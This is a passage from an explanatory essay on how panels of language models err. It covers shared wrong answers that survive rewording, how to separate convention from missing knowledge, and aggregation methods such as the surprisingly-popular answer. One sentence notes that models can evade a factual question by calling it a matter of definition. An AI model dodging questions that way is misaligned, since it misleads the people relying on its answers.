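The direction of the errors is more convincing, because all three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This bias may come from human writing. On questions from before ChatGPT's release, human forecasting errors varied across topics much as the models' errors did, with a correlation of 0.87. But that comparison covers only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in the smaller set of questions from after the release.

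### Whether rewording would expose a shared error

Rewording can expose an error if it makes the models disagree or change their answer, even if the new answer is also wrong. Whether this happens depends on why they made the mistake. In the forecasting study, an investigator could also ask for the probability that an event will *not* happen. If the models simply favor high numbers, their probabilities for the two versions will add up to more than 1, which exposes the bias. If they actually expect too many events to happen, the probabilities will add up to 1 and rewording will not expose the error. Spiro used one standard prompt, so the study does not distinguish these explanations.

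The hardest Colombian law questions were hard for several reasons. The first three columns below cover the likely causes that Manrique and colleagues identified, and the last column is an assessment of what rewording could do.

| Likely cause | Area of law | Subject of the question | Could rewording lead models to the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt left out a document | Administrative | A resolution from 2014 | Only if the new version includes the document |
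| The ruling is too recent | Constitutional | Job protection under a 2024 ruling | No |
| The correct option is "both" | Procedural | Authority over consumer protection | Possibly, if models answer in their own words |
| The question contains an error | Tax | The penalty for correcting a return late | Only if someone fixes the error |

Manrique and colleagues used one fixed prompt for all the multiple-choice questions, so they did not test the effect of rewording. When models lack a document or a recent ruling, rewording might still make their guesses vary, which would show that they do not know the answer. It would not show this if the same wrong option seemed most plausible in every version.

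Tests on single models show that wrong answers can be very stable. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) includes a test of Gemma 2 on 200 medical questions, each in five prompt styles. The model chose the same wrong option all five times on 77 of the questions, so at least 38.5% of its stable answers were wrong. Gemma 2 is a small model, so this rate probably overstates the problem for current leading models.

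Faghih and colleagues provide similar evidence for larger models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4.1 received the same grade under every wording on 70% of the questions, but it answered only 38% of all questions correctly in the original wording. It therefore consistently got wrong or declined to answer at least 45% of the questions with stable grades. The share on which it repeated the same mistake may be lower, since different wrong answers to a question receive the same grade.

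Refusals can make a model look even more stable. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer nearly all of the SimpleQA questions, so it received the same grade under every wording on 96% of them, although it answered fewer than 1% correctly. An investigator should leave refusals out when calculating how often answers survive rewording.

Rewording does correct some mistakes. Faghih and colleagues found that, when questions were reworded, some models answered an additional 30% of them correctly in at least one wording. They interpret this as knowledge that the original wording did not bring out, but a model that gets several attempts will also be right more often by luck. And without an answer key, an investigator would not know which of the differing answers to trust.

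Asking models to paraphrase a question before answering it helped only slightly. On a subset of SimpleQA, this raised GPT-4.1's share of correct answers from 39.4% to 41.8%, while its share of incorrect answers stayed at about 50%. GPT-3.5 answered many more questions, but most of the additional answers were wrong. Its share of correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, and its share of incorrect answers rose from 40% to 68%.

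These tests scored each model separately, so they do not show how often a whole panel would keep the same wrong answer. If the models' stable mistakes fall on different questions, the panel will often disagree, which reveals the problem without any rewording. But the leaderboard results suggest that these mistakes often fall on the same questions and the same tempting options, in which case the whole panel can agree on a wrong answer and keep it when the question is reworded.

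## Telling convention from ignorance after a flip

The two main explanations for a flip are that the question may be convention-bound or that it may be a factual question the models cannot answer. The flip itself hardly helps to distinguish them, since the illustrative calculation with Bayes' rule gave odds of only 6 to 5 in favor of ignorance. But the two explanations predict different results in other tests. If a further result is four times as likely under convention as under ignorance, the odds become 10 to 3 in favor of convention.

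It makes sense to first repeat the question unchanged, and also with the order and labels of the options swapped, because a flip that comes from chance or from the answer format needs no further explanation.

### Naming the standard

The simplest follow-up adds a standard to the question. Suppose a panel answers "no" to "Is Pluto a planet?" but splits when asked whether Pluto belongs among the planets. In 2006, the International Astronomical Union (IAU) defined a planet in our solar system as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough to be nearly round, and has cleared other objects from the neighborhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the third condition. If adding "under the IAU's 2006 definition" leads the panel to agree on "no" for both wordings, the original question probably lacked a standard.

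This result is weak on its own, because the added words may work as a hint. A model might recall that Pluto lost its status in 2006 and answer "no" without applying the definition. Naming a rival standard makes the test stronger. Some planetary scientists prefer a geophysical definition, which counts round bodies smaller than stars whatever their orbits, and so includes Pluto. If the panel flipped because the question lacked a standard, it should answer "no" in both frames under the first definition and "yes" in both under the geophysical one. If the models lack information, neither standard should help, just as defining "fish" would not help a panel determine whether the number of fish in the North Sea is even. An investigator can also add an irrelevant standard, such as the metric system, as a control. If that restores agreement too, the content of the definition was not the cause.

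Models may not know the standard, so the prompt should include its text. Otherwise, the models could keep disagreeing just because they have not learned the definition.

A more serious problem is that almost any question gets different answers under different assumptions. A panel would agree that cholera comes from bad air according to the miasma theory and from a bacterium according to the germ theory, but the cause of cholera is still a factual question, because one of the theories is wrong. Similarly, models may agree about what a utilitarian would do in a moral dilemma, but this doesn't settle whether utilitarianism is correct. Under Lewis's definition, a question is convention-bound only if the other standard could have served as well. An investigator can ask whether any observation would show that one of the standards is wrong. Evidence from microscopes and water supplies counted against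 the miasma theory, but no observation through a telescope could refute the IAU's definition.

### Generating clarified versions

An investigator with thousands of questions cannot look up standards for each one. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to suggest what information a question might be missing. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarified version specifies the United States, and others specify other countries. A model then answers each version several times.

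The method measures variation with entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of answer *i*. Entropy is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 bit if two answers are equally common. The entropy of all the answers together has two parts:

total = ambiguity + remaining uncertainty.

The remaining uncertainty is the average entropy within each clarified version. The ambiguity is whatever is left, and it measures how much the answers differ between versions. Suppose there are two clarified versions of each of these questions:

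| Question | First version | Second version | Total | Ambiguity | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many continents are there? | Always seven | Always six | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Is the number of fish even? | "Yes" half the time | "Yes" half the time | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The total is the same for both questions, so only the split distinguishes a missing standard from missing knowledge. The method can also detect a convention when the answer never flips. A model that always answers "seven" in ordinary English may answer "six" or "four" when the clarified versions specify other ways of counting.

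Hou and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, a now-obsolete OpenAI model. They used 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people marked the ambiguous questions, and AmbigInst, a set of instructions they created. The table gives each score's AUROC for telling ambiguous items from clear ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in ordinary answers | 0.549 | 0.660 |
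| The model's own rating of ambiguity | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Ambiguity, with clarifications from a model | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Ambiguity, with clarifications from the dataset | 0.898 | 0.967 |

Variation in ordinary answers hardly predicted which AmbigQA questions were ambiguous. This fits the earlier conclusion that an unstable answer is poor evidence of convention. The method did much better with the dataset's own clarifications than with a model's, so the main difficulty is coming up with the right clarifications. Some ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages.

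A high ambiguity score can also come from a missing detail that has nothing to do with convention. "Who is the president of this country?" is missing only the name of the country. In another example, someone asks for the lowest number on the FM dial, which varies by country. A high score suggests that something is missing, but a person still has to decide whether the missing detail is a standard.

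Small samples can also make ignorance look like ambiguity. Suppose a model guesses a different number every time, and an investigator collects ten answers to each of two clarified versions. The 20 distinct answers have an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, while the ten within each version have an entropy of 3.32 bits. The difference is 1 bit, the same as for the continents question, even though the clarifications had no effect. In Hou and colleagues' test, which also used ten answers, clear AmbigQA questions averaged 0.28 instead of 0, and ambiguous ones averaged 0.67. An investigator can estimate this error by scoring two sets of answers to the same version as if they came from different versions, and then subtract it from the original score.

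### Asking in other languages

Asking a question in another language can suggest a different convention without naming it. If the number of continents is a convention, models that answer seven in English should tend to answer six in Greek, because Greek schools teach six. Models that know a fact should give the same answer in both languages.

Answers to factual questions can also change with the language, so the investigator should write down the expected answer for each language beforehand. A model may have learned from far less Greek text than English text, and so make more mistakes in Greek. Those mistakes should be scattered or unrelated to local custom, while an answer based on convention should match the one written down. Asking for a list of the continents also helps, since Greek and Russian schools both teach six but count different ones.

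The language of a question can also suggest where the speaker lives. The FM band starts at 76 megahertz in Japan and at about 88 in the United States, so a model might reasonably give a different lowest frequency when asked in Japanese. Naming the country in both versions removes this difference. A panel that answers "seven" in every language may be carrying over the English custom, so stability across languages is not strong evidence of a fact.

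### Supplying evidence or time to reason

Evidence about the subject should settle an unknown fact but not a convention. For example, anyone with a key could count the steps in the tower of a small village church, but the number may never have appeared in print. If a panel's estimates change with the wording, giving all the models the builder's plans should produce one answer that holds in both frames. A detailed map should not produce the same agreement on the number of continents, because the models already know where the land is.

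The evidence must describe the subject without stating the disputed answer. Models often adopt an answer that appears in the prompt, so a textbook passage that gives the number of continents as six might move the whole panel from seven to six for that reason alone.

Collecting more answers does not replace evidence. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 100 yes-or-no questions about events after the models' training data ended. They pooled 125 answers to each question and combined them in five ways, including a majority vote. Every method did about as well as chance. The outcomes were already known, so a news report would have settled each question.

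Models that lack information can also be wrong in the same direction. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities that are hard to look up. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures that are less sensitive to extreme quantities. It stayed between 0.60 and 0.69 after the researchers also removed the errors' general trend with the size of the quantity. Debate among the models improved on a single model by only 2% to 8%, depending on the question set. A panel could therefore give similar estimates of the number of steps, and discussion would probably do little to correct them.

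More reasoning time helps when a model has the information it needs but has not used it. A model can check whether 91 is prime by trying to divide it by 7, but it can't work out how many steps are in the tower by reasoning. Reasoning also made some models' answers to moral dilemmas more stable, so a flip that disappears with reasoning was not necessarily about a fact.

### Showing both frames together

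In a within-subject experiment, each participant answers both versions of a question. Experiments on models usually present each version in a separate session, but an investigator can put both wordings in one prompt and ask for a single answer.

Each model then gives a single answer and can't flip, so the useful test is whether the panel agrees on it. Models that have the information, or can work it out, should agree, much as Tversky and Kahneman's participants all chose the better gamble after seeing the outcomes added up. Models that lack the information will give consistent answers that are still uninformed. If a prompt asks whether the number of fish is even or odd, each model will choose one, but their choices may differ, or they may all choose the option printed first. Swapping the order of the two options would reveal that habit.

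A convention-bound question should lead some models to point out that the answer depends on a definition. The prompt therefore needs to allow this reply, as well as "there is not enough information". If models can answer only "yes" or "no", their answers can't show the difference the investigator is looking for. Even these replies need checking, because models can evade a factual question by calling it a matter of definition.

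Researchers do not appear to have used this test to separate convention from ignorance in panels. The closest result is from *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, where stating both probabilities in every prompt nearly eliminated the framing effect. Those questions were requests for advice, though, and many had no single correct answer.

### Picking, guessing and coordinating

Some flips involve a free choice, such as picking a metaphor or a number between 1 and 100, where no standard is missing. The models may still agree because one option is a focal point. Changing the instruction can help identify these cases.

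Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, gave people multiple-choice questions with three different instructions:

- *pick*: choose any option;
- *guess*: predict what a randomly paired participant would choose;
- *coordinate*: try to choose the same option as the other person.

Two experiments compared theories of how people find focal points. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, people start from what others would choose without thinking and respond to that. According to team reasoning, they look for the choice that would work best if both people followed the same reasoning. One experiment supported team reasoning and the other cognitive hierarchy theory. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) tested a simpler explanation, in which people respond as if their partner were choosing at random, and noted that the mechanism was not firmly established.

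A model that knows a fact should give the same answer under all three instructions. If the choice is free, agreement should rise when the instruction changes from "pick" to "coordinate", and the most common option may change too. But models that lack information can also coordinate, and might all say 100 if told to match one another's estimates of the number of steps in the tower. A dominant custom can also look like a fact, since "seven" is both the usual number of continents and the best answer for someone trying to match. The test is therefore better at identifying free choices than at separating convention from ignorance.

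The coordination index measures agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen participants match. If *n* participants answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is

CI = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

If six models out of ten choose one option, three choose another and one chooses a third, the index is (30 + 6 + 0)/90 = 0.4. A normalized version multiplies this by the number of available options. With five options, the normalized index would be 2, meaning the models matched about twice as often as they would by choosing at random.

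In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the same 28 questions, 14 from an experiment in Amsterdam and 14 from one in Nottingham, with around 50 human participants. Each model answered each question 90 times, in three random orders of the options. The main comparison with people used seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families.

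The models matched more often than people when told only to pick, but their advantage shrank when the instruction was to guess or coordinate. Under those instructions, they remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. When people choose differently while picking but alike while coordinating, the change shows that they were free to choose. Models already tend to choose alike when picking, so their agreement has less room to rise and the test is less informative for them than for people.

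Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning level of GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B and found that more reasoning did not improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote a long rationale and then chose the first option on the list, which is a poor way to match because the order was random. This is the clearest evidence so far that reasoning does not settle a free choice. But if reasoning doesn't help, that does not by itself show the choice is free, because reasoning also fails when models lack information.

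The models did better, matching or outperforming people, when the researchers asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans. Asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect. The models had apparently learned something about human customs that they did not use under the ordinary instruction.

Focal points and facts can coincide. Aharon and colleagues also asked models to predict where searchers had found 65 missing hikers. The best prompt about likely human behavior reduced the average error by only 11 meters across all cases. On the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker was near a salient feature, such as a road or a trail junction, the error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 meters. GPT-5.5 made these judgments from maps that showed the true location, so a search team could not have selected the same cases in advance.

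Models can agree even when no answer seems to stand out. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, reached 0.35 for some pairs of models. A shared bias toward one letter cannot explain this, because kappa already corrects for it. The models must have responded similarly to particular strings. They may have copied a letter from the string, since about three-quarters of strings drawn from the ordinary keyboard characters contain a capital A, B, C or D.

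### Answers that are more popular than expected

Another approach is to have models predict each other's answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. The method is meant to recover a correct answer that only a minority knows.

The standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Suppose 80% of people say "yes" and predict that 95% will do so. The other 20% know the correct answer, but also know that the mistake is common, so they predict 80%. The average prediction is

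0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%.

Only 80% actually say "yes", so "no" is more popular than expected, and the method correctly chooses it. In tests with people, on topics including state capitals, diagnoses by dermatologists and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, according to MIT.

The method does not separate facts from conventions. Suppose instead that 80% of a group says there are seven continents and expects 95% to agree. The other 20% learned six at school but know that seven is common, so they predict that 80% will say seven. The numbers are the same as before, and the method chooses six. The minority knows about the majority's answer, but it follows another custom and is no better informed. Prelec and colleagues also intended the method for judgments of artistic merit, so a winning answer need not be a fact.

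With AI models, the method often fails even on factual questions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked their five models what percentage of language models would answer "yes" and found no consistent gain over a majority vote. On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, choosing the opposite of the method's answer was right 80% of the time, so the method itself must have been right only about 20% of the time. An appendix reports large gains on this exam, which could still be true because the paper also mentions an accuracy of 5.7% on these questions, and 20% would be a large improvement on that. The scores are low partly because the exam's makers had removed questions that leading models could answer.

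The method works only if some models give the correct answer and predict that others will miss it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models predicted one another's votes much better than they judged whether an answer was correct. If models share a mistake and predict that the others will make it too, the method has no correct minority to detect.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, used a version that needs no stated predictions. It estimates each model's predictions from how often the models' answers match on other questions. They tested 16 panels of four models each. On the knowledge questions of MMLU, the method did worse than a majority vote in all 16 panels. On UltraFeedback, where models choose the better of two replies, it did better in 15. It may have gained there by breaking ties well, since four models choosing between two options often tie, so this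 result alone doesn't show that the method suits matters of taste. A third set of questions, about whether women would stay in a health program, also had two options, but the method beat the majority vote in only 4 panels.

Shuo Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, found a similar result with four models and 871 questions about reviewing computer code. Prelec's method and several related methods were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, but the average error in their estimates of how likely an answer was to be correct was 21% to 32% lower. Predicted popularity may therefore help an investigator decide how far to trust a consensus, even if it is a poor way to choose the answer.

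### Three questions worked through

The table below applies the tests to three questions whose answers might change with the wording. A dagger marks a prediction that researchers do not appear to have tested by asking a panel that kind of question.

| Test | Number of continents | Steps in a village church tower | Metaphor for time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a standard | Seven under one school curriculum, six under another† | Guesses still vary† | No standard is missing; asking for a startling metaphor reduces agreement |
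| Generate clarified versions | Answers differ between versions but agree within each† | Guesses vary within every version† | Different occasions call for different images† |
| Use another language | Seven in English, six in Greek† | Guesses vary in both languages† | The image may follow local idioms† |
| Supply evidence | A map changes nothing† | The builder's plans produce one number† | No evidence is relevant |
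| Allow more reasoning | More models say that it depends on the definition† | Little change without the plans† | No more agreement, as with other free choices |
| Show both frames | Models choose one custom or ask for a standard† | Each model makes one consistent guess† | Each model writes one metaphor, often about a river† |
| Ask models to coordinate | Seven† | A round number, such as 100† | River† |
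| Choose the unexpectedly popular answer | Possibly six, if its supporters expect seven† | Useful only if some models know the number† | Finds an underestimated image, not a correct one† |

The two most useful tests are naming a standard and supplying evidence. Naming a standard should settle the number of continents, and supplying evidence should settle the number of steps. Neither test settles the choice of metaphor, but neither would settle the number of fish in the North Sea, because nobody has the evidence. To tell those two cases apart, an investigator has to ask what would make an answer wrong. A count of the fish, if anyone could carry it out, would show that a wrong number was wrong, but a second metaphor does not make the first one incorrect.

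Even counting the church tower's steps involves a small convention, since people could disagree about whether the threshold counts as a step. That disagreement would change the answer by one, while guesses might differ by dozens. Stating a counting rule would remove only the small difference, so an investigator should record how much each test narrows the range of answers, as well as whether the panel reaches a consensus.
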